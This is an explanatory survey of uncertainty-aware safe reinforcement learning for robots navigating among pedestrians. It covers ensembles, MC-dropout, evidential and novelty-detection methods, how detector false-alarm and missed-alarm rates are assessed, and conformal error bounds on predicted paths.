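# Uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning for robot navigation around pedestrians

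## The navigation task, the learned policy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Delivery robots, cleaning machines and slow shuttles increasingly share pavements, corridors and campuses with pedestrians. Many research systems steer these machines with a policy, a learned function that turns observations into movement commands. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning. A program tries out movements in a simulator, receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts the function to raise the total. This training does not ensure that the policy will be safe around people who behave in ways the simulator did not include. Uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning is meant to address this problem by estimating how reliable the policy and its predictions are at a given moment and making the robot move more cautiously when reliability is low.

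*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how a robot trained only among simulated people who step aside for it performs among people who do not. In the simulator, twenty people and one robot cross a square of 12 by 12 metres. The robot hit someone in 0.93% of test episodes when people stepped aside, as in training, and in 49.52% when they ignored it. Policies trained from the start among people who ignore the robot collided in 2.93% of episodes with such people and in 0.08% with people who step aside. Each figure averages three separately trained policies, with 1,250 simulated episodes each.

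All of these policies already received a running estimate of the prediction error for every pedestrian, but the estimate did not make up for training a policy only with pedestrians who give way.

### From laser scan to wheels

On a real robot, the policy runs near the end of a series of components, and the robot that Yao and colleagues built has the usual ones. A laser scanner measures distances to the surroundings about six times a second. A neural network detector picks out the clusters of points that are people. A tracker gives each detected person a lasting identity and estimates their position and velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a simple motion model with noisy measurements. The tracker also fills in frames in which the detector missed someone. A path predictor extends each track five steps into the future. The policy takes the tracks, the predictions and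 the robot's goal and outputs a velocity, which the motor controller converts into wheel speeds.

Each stage of perception can pass errors to the next. The detector on this robot has a published average precision (a combined score for missed and false detections) of 70.3%. The tracker discards any track with valid detections in fewer than 90% of its frames, which removes false tracks but could also remove a real pedestrian whom the detector keeps losing. At six scans a second, someone walking at 1.34 metres per second moves 22 centimetres between scans. *DUGM-R* (2026), a proposal for robots in offices and waiting areas, starts from the problem that the robot has only estimates of where people are and how fast they move, and that these estimates get worse with occlusion, short tracks and mix-ups between people. It gives the policy each motion estimate together with its uncertainty.

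### Navigation as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, the policy receives an observation at each time step, typically the robot's own position, velocity and goal plus the position, velocity and radius of each person nearby. It then outputs an action, which for Yao and colleagues is a velocity with two components; other systems use a speed and a change of heading. The simulator advances the robot and the people by one time step and gives a reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the robot reaches its goal, collides or runs out of time, here after 50 seconds.

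The reward in that system is +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and 2 for every metre of progress towards the goal. A robot that covers 8 metres and arrives collects 26 points, while one that gains 6 metres and then hits somebody ends with −8. (These sums ignore the slight discount that training usually applies to later rewards.) Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, which is the average over the episodes that the simulator generates. If one episode in a thousand contained a person who ignores the robot, and every such episode ended in the same collision, the average would fall by about 0.03 points. Fixing the fault would therefore raise the average very little, and would not raise it at all if the simulator never generated such a person.

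In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) model navigation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the next state depends on the present state and action but the robot observes only part of that state. The robot can observe each person's position, velocity and radius, but not their goal, preferred speed and orientation, or radius of personal space. A laser measures distances to surfaces, and comparing successive scans gives velocity, but neither reveals a person's destination until the person acts on it. If two people are at the same spot with the same velocity, one heading for a door on the left and the other for a lift on the right, they produce identical observations until one of them turns.

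The robot can sometimes infer a person's goal from how they have been walking, which is one reason these networks often include a memory of past observations. But in the simulator that Yao and colleagues used, each person has a 50% chance of drawing a new goal every five steps, and the robot cannot predict the next draw from past movement.

### The people in the simulator

Simulated pedestrians in this literature mostly follow one of two models, and a policy adapts to whichever one it trains with.

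Under optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), two simulated agents on course to collide split the velocity change needed to avoid each other. The experimenter decides whether the robot counts as one of the agents. If it does, the simulated people do their share of avoiding it, and the policy can learn to rely on that. If it doesn't, they are non-reacting pedestrians, who avoid one another but walk as though the robot were absent. Yao and colleagues describe this second arrangement as common practice, and their cross-test is a good argument for it. Real streets have both people who react to a robot and people who don't, such as those looking at their phones.

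The older social force model, which Helbing and Molnár proposed in 1995 in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treats pedestrians as if they move under several forces, which represent motives rather than physical pushes. One force pulls a pedestrian back towards a desired velocity, and its strength is the difference between desired and actual velocity divided by a relaxation time of half a second. Other people and walls repel the pedestrian, and this repulsion fades exponentially with distance. In their simulations, the repulsive potential between people falls to a little over a third of its value with each additional 0.3 metres of distance. Anything outside the pedestrian's 200-degree field of view has half the effect. Desired speeds vary around a mean of 1.34 metres per second. Under these rules, the simulated crowds formed lanes in a corridor and took turns at a narrow door,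 as real crowds do.

The full model also has an attraction term, for friends, street artists or shop windows, and a random term for moments when passing on the left is as good as passing on the right. Helbing and Molnár left both out of their simulations for simplicity. They also restricted the model to standard situations, in which people react more or less automatically, and left new or complex situations to other kinds of model. Someone meeting a delivery robot for the first time is arguably in a new situation, and a child may run up to touch the robot instead of keeping away from it.

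Yao and colleagues plotted crowds from the two models side by side and found that ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another than social-force pedestrians. For a policy trained with ORCA, a social-force crowd is therefore out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations the policy was trained on, but not necessarily harder. The study's ORCA-trained policy collided in 2.93% of episodes among the kind of pedestrians it had trained with, and in only 1.04% among social-force pedestrians. The rate rose to 12.75% when a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second.

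### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a woman is walking down a corridor towards the robot, and the corridor forks just ahead of her. Half the people who come this way turn left and half turn right. A predictor trained on a million such walks will correctly give even odds. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) uses almost the same example. Sensor noise is also a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

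Suppose a man comes down the corridor on an electric scooter, but the predictor was trained only on people walking. Its predictions for him are unreliable, even though his path may be more regular than the woman's. This is epistemic uncertainty, also called model uncertainty. It comes from having too little relevant training data, and more of that data would reduce it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Asked whether a coin will land heads or tails, or whether "kichwa" means head or tail, a person who knows no Swahili gives even odds both times, but only the word can be looked up. They concede that the distinction may not matter to an agent that must decide at once, because the odds are the same in both cases. It is useful when the agent can postpone the decision or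 gather information first, as a robot at walking speed often can by slowing down. The two kinds of uncertainty also require different engineering. For the woman at the fork, the robot needs room on both sides however much more data is collected, whereas encounters with scooters should be added to the training set.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) depends on what the robot's sensors measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the data can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, a robot that measures only a pedestrian's position, velocity and radius cannot tell which way she will turn, but it might be able to if a camera also detected the direction of her gaze.

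Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on which data are collected. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small proof that closely fits the opening case. It involves two circumstances, A and B, and a hidden fact that determines what happens in B but has no influence on A. If all the training data come from A, the uncertainty about B stays at exactly one bit however many observations of A are added, and a single noiseless observation of B removes it. If A is people who step aside and B is people who have not noticed the robot, ten million more episodes with the first group may teach the policy nothing about the second. If B appears in only one of every ten thousand encounters, Young's bound implies that it takes thousands of encounters for learning to get under way. The construction is idealised, and real groups of pedestrians presumably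 share habits that carry over from one to the other, but it shows why the word "relevant" matters in the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

Specialists do not agree on how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, find no universally accepted definition, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can cover. The two quantities are also hard to measure separately. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), neither of two common techniques could separate them. The distinction is still useful for thinking about what a robot lacks, but a number that a software package labels "epistemic" deserves more suspicion.

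### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A neural network returns an output for any input of the right format, and nothing in the calculation marks an input as unusual. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of classifier becomes more confident, not less, on inputs far from its training data.

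ReLU networks are built from units that pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the network's scores are straight-line functions of the input. An input that moves away from the training data in almost any fixed direction eventually enters a region that never ends. From there the scores change at a constant rate, so the leading score's margin keeps growing. If "no collision" leads "collision" by 2 points, the usual conversion into probabilities gives 88% confidence. About twice as far out, the lead is 4 points and the confidence is 98%. At a lead of 8 points, it is 99.97%. No training example supports this increase. Rescaling the output afterwards does not fix the problem, but a different architecture can. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks,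 whose units respond only near stored points, return towards even odds far from the data.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and a pedestrian's distance and speed are bounded, so it explains a tendency but does not prove anything about a particular robot. The problem is in one respect worse for a policy than for a classifier, because a policy that outputs only a velocity command gives no measure of confidence in that command.

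The robot can also be wrong without warning when it meets an unfamiliar kind of person but its observations look familiar, as in the opening case. Lütjens and colleagues trained a system with cooperative simulated agents, tested it on uncooperative ones and found no significant rise in its uncertainty estimate. One explanation they offer is that cooperative agents also walk in a straight line while they are still far off. Someone who will not step aside therefore looks just like someone who will, until the point where the cooperative person would have turned. Before then, a method that detects unfamiliar inputs cannot tell the two apart. Protection has to come from training data that include such people or from a margin that the robot always keeps.

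### Three places to use the estimate

An uncertainty estimate makes nobody safer until it changes a command, and there are three points at which it can.

Uncertainty can influence the robot's choice when it compares actions. The system lists candidate movements, predicts the chance of collision for each and adds a penalty where that prediction is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) does this for obstacles, and Lütjens and colleagues do it for pedestrians. The penalty is explicit and a builder can adjust its weight, but the robot must evaluate every candidate at every step.

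The uncertainty estimate can be built into training. The policy receives it as part of its observation, and the training procedure penalizes unsafe movement. Yao and colleagues, for instance, limit how far the robot intrudes into the areas where people may soon be. At run time the policy then needs only one pass through the network, which takes milliseconds. But the policy has to learn how to respond to high uncertainty, and that response can fail outside the training conditions, like everything else it has learned. The 49.52% collision rate is an example of such a failure.

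The uncertainty estimate can also trigger an override while the policy runs. A shield checks the policy's actions at run time and replaces any that cannot be accepted as safe with those of a simpler fallback controller. Flögel and colleagues switch from socially interactive driving to conservative collision avoidance when the policy's uncertainty is high. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs shields at run time from error bounds around predicted paths. Overrides leave the policy unchanged, which makes them attractive for existing systems. However, Kahn and colleagues object that a learned safety check may itself classify a completely novel scene as safe, and Lütjens and colleagues object that abrupt switching makes a vehicle uncomfortable and hard to predict. *DUGM-R* combines approaches by including uncertainty in the policy's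 observation and adding a separate recovery policy that takes over when estimated risk is high.

The research began with fixed obstacles. In 2017 Kahn and colleagues trained a small drone and a radio-controlled car to go slowly wherever their collision predictions were uncertain, and a year later Lütjens and colleagues applied the idea to simulated pedestrians. Researchers then turned from the network's own uncertainty to the errors of path predictors. Two preprints from late 2022, both published in 2023, introduced conformal prediction to planning among moving agents. This method uses past prediction errors to set error bounds that hold for a chosen share of cases. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) computed the bounds from trajectories recorded beforehand, while *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) updated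 them from errors observed during navigation. Yao and colleagues brought the adaptive method into reinforcement learning in 2025. In August 2026 *CoCoNav* (2026) combined the adaptive method with model predictive control, which plans many short movements, executes the first step of the best one and then plans again, and tested the result in simulated crowds and on a four-legged robot.

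## Measuring the network's own uncertainty

A useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low for the woman at the fork, whose situation is common in the training data, and high for the man on the scooter. A single trained network doesn't provide this estimate, so the usual approach is to run several networks, or several altered copies of one network, on the same observation and use the spread of their outputs as the estimate.

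### Ensembles and dropout

Kahn and colleagues build a bootstrapped ensemble by sampling the robot's recorded runs at random, with replacement, to make several new data sets of the same size. Each new set repeats some records and omits about 37% of them. They train one network on each set, starting from different random weights. Each network takes an observation and a candidate movement and outputs the probability of a collision. The networks learn nearly the same answer where records are dense, because every set contains many similar cases, but their outputs spread out where records are sparse, because the answer depends on which few cases are in a network's training set.

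MC-dropout gets its spread of outputs from one network. Dropout sets each unit to zero with a fixed probability on every training pass, a common way to stop a network from memorising its data. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but for MC-dropout they leave it on, feed the same observation through the network many times and collect the outputs. Each random pattern of missing units acts as a slightly different network, so the method approximates an ensemble without the computation of training several networks.

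Both methods produce N predictions, p₁ to pₙ, for the same observation and movement. The formulas for their mean m and variance v are

m = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

v = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − m)²

Suppose five networks predict the chance of hitting someone if the robot keeps its course. For a familiar pedestrian they return 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The mean is 0.10, the variance is 0.0002 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.014. For the man on the scooter they return 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.35. The mean is again 0.10, but the variance is 0.0159, about 79 times as large, and the standard deviation is 0.126. A controller that used only the mean would treat the two people alike. Four of the five networks predict a lower risk for the man on the scooter than any of them predicts for the pedestrian, so a robot with just one of these networks, chosen at random, would have a four-in-five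 chance of getting no warning.

Kahn and colleagues point out that an ensemble needs many members for an accurate estimate, but a robot can run only a few. They used 50 networks in simulation but 5 on the real drone and car. If the outputs were normally distributed, a variance computed from 5 of them would typically be off by about 70%, and one computed from 50 by about 20%. MC-dropout needs less computation but, they note, tends to underestimate the uncertainty. They therefore combined the two methods, and Lütjens and colleagues did the same for pedestrians, with five networks and twenty dropout passes through each. Computing the resulting hundred predictions took 32 milliseconds per step on a small cloud computer. These predictions carry less information than those of a hundred separately trained networks would, because each group of twenty shares one set of weights.

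### Variance before or after the sigmoid

The last stage of a collision predictor is usually a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which converts a raw score y into a probability between 0 and 1. Kahn and colleagues compute the spread of the raw scores because the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so very different scores can give nearly the same probability.

For example, take five networks with raw scores of −12, −10, −9, −8 and −6. The mean is −9 and the standard deviation is 2. After the sigmoid, all five probabilities are below 0.25%, and their standard deviation is 0.09 percentage points. If every score were 9 higher, from −3 to 3, the standard deviation of the scores would still be 2, but that of the probabilities would be 32 percentage points. The sigmoid hides the networks' disagreement in the first case, where the average prediction is "no collision", which is the prediction that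 lets a robot drive on.

Disagreement between the networks can matter even when every network puts the risk below 0.25%, because the scores may not be trustworthy. Hein and colleagues proved that the scores of ReLU networks, the type that Kahn and colleagues used, can keep growing in magnitude far from the training data, with no data to support them. A very negative average score is therefore weak evidence of safety.

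Lütjens and colleagues compute the variance of the probabilities themselves, so their estimate is susceptible to this problem. The estimate also cannot exceed 0.25, the maximum variance of numbers between 0 and 1.

### Splitting the uncertainty of a policy

Flögel and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the policy itself, rather than using a separate network to predict collisions. They try to separate the epistemic part of this uncertainty from the aleatoric part.

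Their policy issues two commands, a speed and a change of heading. For each command the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a bell curve from which training draws the action. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the widely used training algorithm that they start from, the variance is one setting for all situations. They let it depend on the observation, so that the policy can be precise in one scene and loose in another. Then they run K = 20 passes with dropout, or 20 separately trained policies, and compute

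epistemic uncertainty = variance of the K means μ₁ to μₖ

aleatoric uncertainty = mean of the K variances σ₁² to σₖ²

Suppose three passes for the woman at the fork give heading changes of −1, 0 and 1 degree, with variances of 90, 100 and 110. The three predictions are close together, but each allows a wide range of headings, so the aleatoric estimate is 100 and the epistemic estimate is 0.67. For the scooter, the passes give −15, 0 and 15 degrees, each with a variance of 4. Each prediction allows only a narrow range of headings, but the three are far apart, so the aleatoric estimate is 4 and the epistemic estimate is 150.

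The variance output could not measure epistemic uncertainty on its own. As Kahn and colleagues explain, a network learns this output only from situations in its training set, so it captures noise in those data and need not grow for unfamiliar inputs. It is also doubtful that a policy's variance output captures aleatoric uncertainty. Flögel and colleagues add a training term that pulls the variance towards zero, with increasing strength, to stop the policy from acting too randomly late in training. The remaining variance describes the randomness in the robot's actions, which may differ from the randomness in people's behaviour.

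To test the split, Flögel and colleagues trained policies in a simple scene in which the robot and one person swap places. They then added noise to the observations or the robot's actions, which was meant to raise aleatoric uncertainty, and made people faster or more numerous, which was meant to raise epistemic uncertainty. For each of these four disturbances, they calculated how much the estimate rose per unit of disturbance, relative to its value in the undisturbed scene. A value of 2.00 means each unit adds twice the undisturbed value. The results for the heading command were as follows.

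| Disturbance | Epistemic, dropout | Epistemic, ensemble | Aleatoric, dropout | Aleatoric, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on observations | 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Noise on actions | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Faster people | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| More people | 1.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Values are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different units (units of noise, multiples of walking speed and additional people). Dropout responded more strongly than the ensemble in seven of the eight comparisons. The speed command shows the same pattern, with an epistemic value of 4.08 for dropout and 0.49 for the ensemble under observation noise. Part of the gap may arise because the ensemble's epistemic estimate was already high in undisturbed scenes, so a given increase was smaller in relative terms.

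The row for faster people is the most relevant to the problem of unfamiliar behaviour. The ensemble's heading estimates did not change when the simulated people moved at up to eight times their preferred speed, whereas with dropout the epistemic estimate at the top speed was about 2.75 times its starting value.

Flögel and colleagues conclude that dropout can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and that the ensemble cannot. The table only partly supports the claim about dropout. Observation noise, intended as an aleatoric disturbance, raised dropout's epistemic estimate three and a half times as steeply as its aleatoric one. They acknowledge that the two estimates moved together and attribute this to training the policy with only one person in one simple scene, which makes every disturbance partly out-of-distribution. They add that an aleatoric estimate is reliable only where epistemic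 uncertainty is low. A rise in both estimates is therefore not enough to conclude that sensor noise is the cause.

The uncertainty measured with dropout also depends on the dropout rate. Flögel and colleagues trained with a rate of 0.1 but raised it to 0.5 to measure uncertainty, and they say that choosing this rate properly is crucial. In a single linear layer, for example, common software drops each input with probability p and scales up the rest, which adds a variance of p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared input contributions. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increases that factor from 0.11 to 1, so the measured variance becomes nine times as large even though the weights, training data and scene are the same.

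An MC-dropout variance therefore has no meaning on an absolute scale. The formula also has no term for the number of training examples. Training data affect the variance only through the weights, and larger inputs raise it whether or not the scene is familiar. This may be one reason dropout responded so strongly to noisy observations.

The variance of the means can also be large when a policy has two good actions. If a robot can get around a person equally well on the left or the right, half the forward passes might turn 20 degrees left and half 20 degrees right. Every pass has found a safe route, although their average would send the robot straight at the person. For robots that learn from demonstrations, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) addresses this by measuring the entropy of the sampled actions, which is low when they fall into a few tight groups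 and high when they are widely scattered.

Flögel and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. In close encounters, the spread inside the part of the network that interprets the scene rose while the uncertainty about the action stayed low.

### Whether the signal rises for unfamiliar behaviour

Lütjens and colleagues tested their combined estimate more directly, by changing what the networks observed and checking whether the estimate rose. They trained with one robot and one simulated pedestrian, who followed the reciprocal avoidance rule from which ORCA developed. At every step the networks predicted the chance of collision for 11 candidate movements, and the published measure is the sum of the 11 variances. The values below are averages over 20 sessions with different random starts, 50 episodes and all time steps. The right-hand column shows the typical spread for one movement, calculated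 by dividing each sum by 11 and taking the square root.

| Condition | Summed variance | Spread per movement |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.18 |
| Noise on position and velocity | 0.820 | 0.27 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | 0.42 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.47 |

The noise had a standard deviation of half a metre for position and half a metre per second for velocity. Uncertainty rose in all four altered conditions, and the increases were large compared with its reported standard deviations, none of which exceeds 0.134. Uncertainty is summed over 11 movements, each contributing at most 0.25, so it cannot exceed about 2.75. It came close to this limit when the position was hidden, which means the predictions were spread almost as widely as possible, with many near 0 and many near 1.

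The figure for training conditions is less reassuring because its spread of 18 percentage points could hide a modest rise. An average over thousands of steps also does not show how often a single reading would be misleading.

All four conditions are sensor faults, in which the simulated pedestrian behaved exactly as in training and only the networks' inputs were wrong. The pedestrian's behaviour changed only in the test with uncooperative pedestrians, where the uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues give no figure for this test, so the size of any rise is unknown, but the same kind of change made Yao and colleagues' robot collide in about half of its episodes.

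The first of their two explanations is that the two kinds of pedestrian look alike from far off. If so, the uncertainty estimate may rise once a cooperative pedestrian would have turned. Averaging over whole episodes would dilute this rise, so an assessor should align the episodes at the distance where cooperative pedestrians begin to turn and compare only the readings after that point.

Even if the network's uncertainty does rise, the robot has little time to respond. Suppose cooperative pedestrians begin to turn at 3 metres. A pedestrian who instead keeps walking straight at 1.34 metres per second, towards a robot driving at 1 metre per second, would meet it 1.3 seconds later, which is seven or eight scans on Yao and colleagues' robot. Uncertainty may also never rise, because people walking straight at close range are common in training whenever the robot has already moved out of the way.

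The second explanation is that dropout is overconfident. Kahn and colleagues' account of dropout supports this, but overconfidence cannot fully explain the result. The same estimator responded clearly to all four sensor faults, and it used a bootstrapped ensemble as well as dropout. If the new behaviour had been unfamiliar to the five networks, their predictions should have diverged even without dropout.

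A builder can use existing data to check whether dropout is at fault, because the total variance is the average variance among each network's twenty passes plus the variance between the five networks' averages. If dropout is at fault, the variance between networks should rise among uncooperative pedestrians while the variance within each network stays flat. With only five networks, though, sampling error could hide a moderate rise. Switching to an ensemble alone may not fix the problem, because the ensemble in Flögel and colleagues' experiment responded less than dropout did, and not at all to faster people.

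The first explanation therefore looks stronger, and it points to a limit of the method. The spread of predictions depends on the current observation, the recent past and the candidate movement, but the calculation never compares an earlier prediction with what the person then did.

### Single-pass estimators and novelty detectors

Much of the recent work tries to avoid the extra computation of repeated passes. Evidential learning estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass through one network, which *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as its advantage over ensembles. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds evidential learning to PPO. *SEVI* (2026), a framework for robots that learn in the real world, uses it to estimate the risk of breaking a safety limit and the epistemic uncertainty of that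 risk.

In the usual version for numerical predictions, the network outputs the prediction and three positive numbers, ν, α and β. The aleatoric estimate is β/(α − 1). Dividing it by ν, which acts as a count of relevant observations, gives the epistemic estimate. With an aleatoric variance of 0.04, the epistemic variance is 0.02 if ν is 2 and 0.0008 if ν is 50.

The weak point is that ν is an output of the network rather than a real count. For an unfamiliar input it is an extrapolation like any other output, so Kahn and colleagues' objection to trained variance outputs applies here too. The version for classifiers has a related gap. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class, with a training term that pushes the total evidence towards zero for examples that the network gets wrong. That term acts only on training examples, so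 it doesn't force the evidence to be low for other inputs.

An image comparison in *probly* (2026) supports this. Evidential models were among the worst methods at using epistemic uncertainty to tell unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. Pedestrian tracks are very different from images, but a robot builder would need a good reason to expect evidential models to do better on them, and should test the method before relying on it.

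Other researchers train a separate detector of unusual situations instead of measuring the policy's uncertainty. Random network distillation, which the 2025 work on failure prediction applies to robot policies, trains a network on familiar observations to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copying error is small for familiar inputs and larger for others, so it serves as a novelty score. The system adds up the scores over a sliding time window and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Setting it up takes only a few successful runs. For a non-reacting pedestrian, it has the same weakness as an ensemble, because if each observation looks ordinary, the sum stays low and the system raises no alarm.

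*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. Its main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reading scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For noisy, missing or shuffled observations, the best detector scored at least 0.998. When observations arrived a few steps late, each one looked plausible by itself, and the best score was 0.697. When the lander's response changed only while it fired its main engine, the best score was 0.636. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720 over all nine faults.

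The lander task involves no pedestrians, but its results show the same pattern as those of Lütjens and colleagues. Corrupted inputs are easy to detect, but a change in how the environment behaves is hard to detect when each input still looks normal.

The detector with the best average, at 0.874, is an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the distance between the actual next state and the closest prediction. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also defines unfamiliarity by transitions rather than single observations. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested the approach more widely in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, using fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for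 each task. Their detector, ACTI, trains one network to predict each step forwards and another to predict it backwards, and scores how far the contrast between the two departs from normal.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty readings | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error, one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
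| Prediction error, ensemble | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

A single network scored by comparing its predictions with what happened did better on all three measures than an ensemble scored only by its members' disagreement, and the scoring took less than a quarter of the time. ACTI did better still, but its backward network did not help. A version with only the forward network had the same AUROC within statistical error and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that simpler version. They attribute the gains to giving the networks the action as an input, standardising the score for each moment of the episode, and averaging it over the last 20 steps.

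These figures come from four kinds of fault, three of which corrupt the recorded observations, so we can learn little from them about changes in behaviour. With late observations, ACTI reached only about 0.68 on the lander. Prediction error also has drawbacks around people. The woman at the fork will produce a large error whenever she takes the branch the network rated less likely, so the score mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The score also rises only after the person has done something unexpected. Still, this kind of score is the most likely to respond when someone who was expected to step aside does not.

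### Missed alarms and false alarms

A robot that acts on an uncertainty score needs a threshold, and assessing how well the score works requires two error rates at that threshold. The missed-alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar cases that score below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the missed-alarm rate. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the error rates at the one the robot uses.

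In the lander tests, the ensemble prediction-error detector had the best AUROC but raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334. The delay was this long because the threshold was the highest score seen in fault-free validation runs. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of fault-free scores, and the same detector's average delay was 12.5 steps. The tasks and faults also differed, so the threshold may not account for the whole change.

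A threshold at the 95th percentile triggers an alarm on 5% of normal readings, or 18 false alarms a minute at six readings a second. Averaging over time reduces false alarms but slows detection. In the later study, lengthening ACTI's averaging window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at medium fault strength and increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

When unfamiliar behaviour is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 10 readings in every 1,000 involve unfamiliar behaviour, and a detector matches the ensemble disagreement in the table, catching 95% of them with false alarms on 34.5% of the rest. It raises 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 342 false ones, so roughly 97% of its alarms are false. With ACTI's false-alarm rate of 12.8%, about 93% are still false. A robot that stopped at each alarm would hardly move, so whether such rates are tolerable depends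 on how mildly the robot responds.

An assessor should measure both rates with paired episodes. In a crowd simulator, this means running each episode twice with the same random seed, starting positions and goals, changing only whether one person reacts to the robot, and comparing the scores at the same time steps. Comparing early with late readings within one episode is misleading, because scores drift for reasons unrelated to any fault. On the lander, one detector (a measure of how fast nearby trajectories diverge) had an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared readings before and after the fault, but 0.539 when they used paired episodes. The drift is probably worse around pedestrians, since the robot comes closer to people during an episode and closeness alone can raise the score.

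A quick check for this drift needs only ordinary episodes, without unfamiliar pedestrians. The assessor labels the last two-thirds of each episode as faulty, although nothing changed, and calculates the AUROC. A value clearly above 0.5 means that the score partly tracks elapsed time. Eight of the fifteen detectors in the larger study failed this test.

The test set should contain changes in behaviour as well as sensor faults: people who ignore the robot, run, stop suddenly or ride scooters, each at several strengths. Mittag and colleagues set the strengths of their faults by the size of the effect on the recorded data. They did this before running any detector, so that nobody could choose levels that favoured a particular method. They also used separate episodes for fitting the detectors, setting the thresholds and testing. They counted each trained policy as one observation, because even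 a hundred episodes with one policy provide little evidence about the method.

The false-alarm rate also needs measuring at each crowd density the robot will meet. In Flögel and colleagues' experiment, adding people raised the uncertainty about the robot's action more than any other disturbance did. A threshold set in a quiet corridor could therefore cause constant alarms in a busy one. Raising the threshold to suit the busy corridor could make the robot miss the scooter in the quiet one.

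Finally, an alarm is useful only if it leaves the robot enough time to act. Twelve steps at six readings a second take two seconds, during which a person walking at 1.34 metres per second covers 2.7 metres. The assessor should find the last moment when the robot could still have braked or turned away, and count any later alarm as a miss.

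## Putting error bounds on predicted pedestrian paths

A robot can check a one-step forecast of a pedestrian's position one step later, and a five-step forecast five steps later, by measuring the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Conformal prediction converts a record of these errors into a bound in metres. The robot then plans around a circle of that radius instead of a single predicted point. A distance is easier to use than the variance of an ensemble because a planner can add it directly to the clearance it keeps.

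### Bounds from recorded errors

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained predictor and a separate set of recorded cases, the calibration set. An engineer runs the predictor on each of the n calibration cases, measures the errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a target miss rate α, the bound is the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 cases and a target of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.42 metres, every new forecast gets a circle of that radius.

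If a new person's error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. This is true for any predictor and any distribution of errors, but a poor predictor produces larger circles. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, and no finite bound guarantees 90% coverage.

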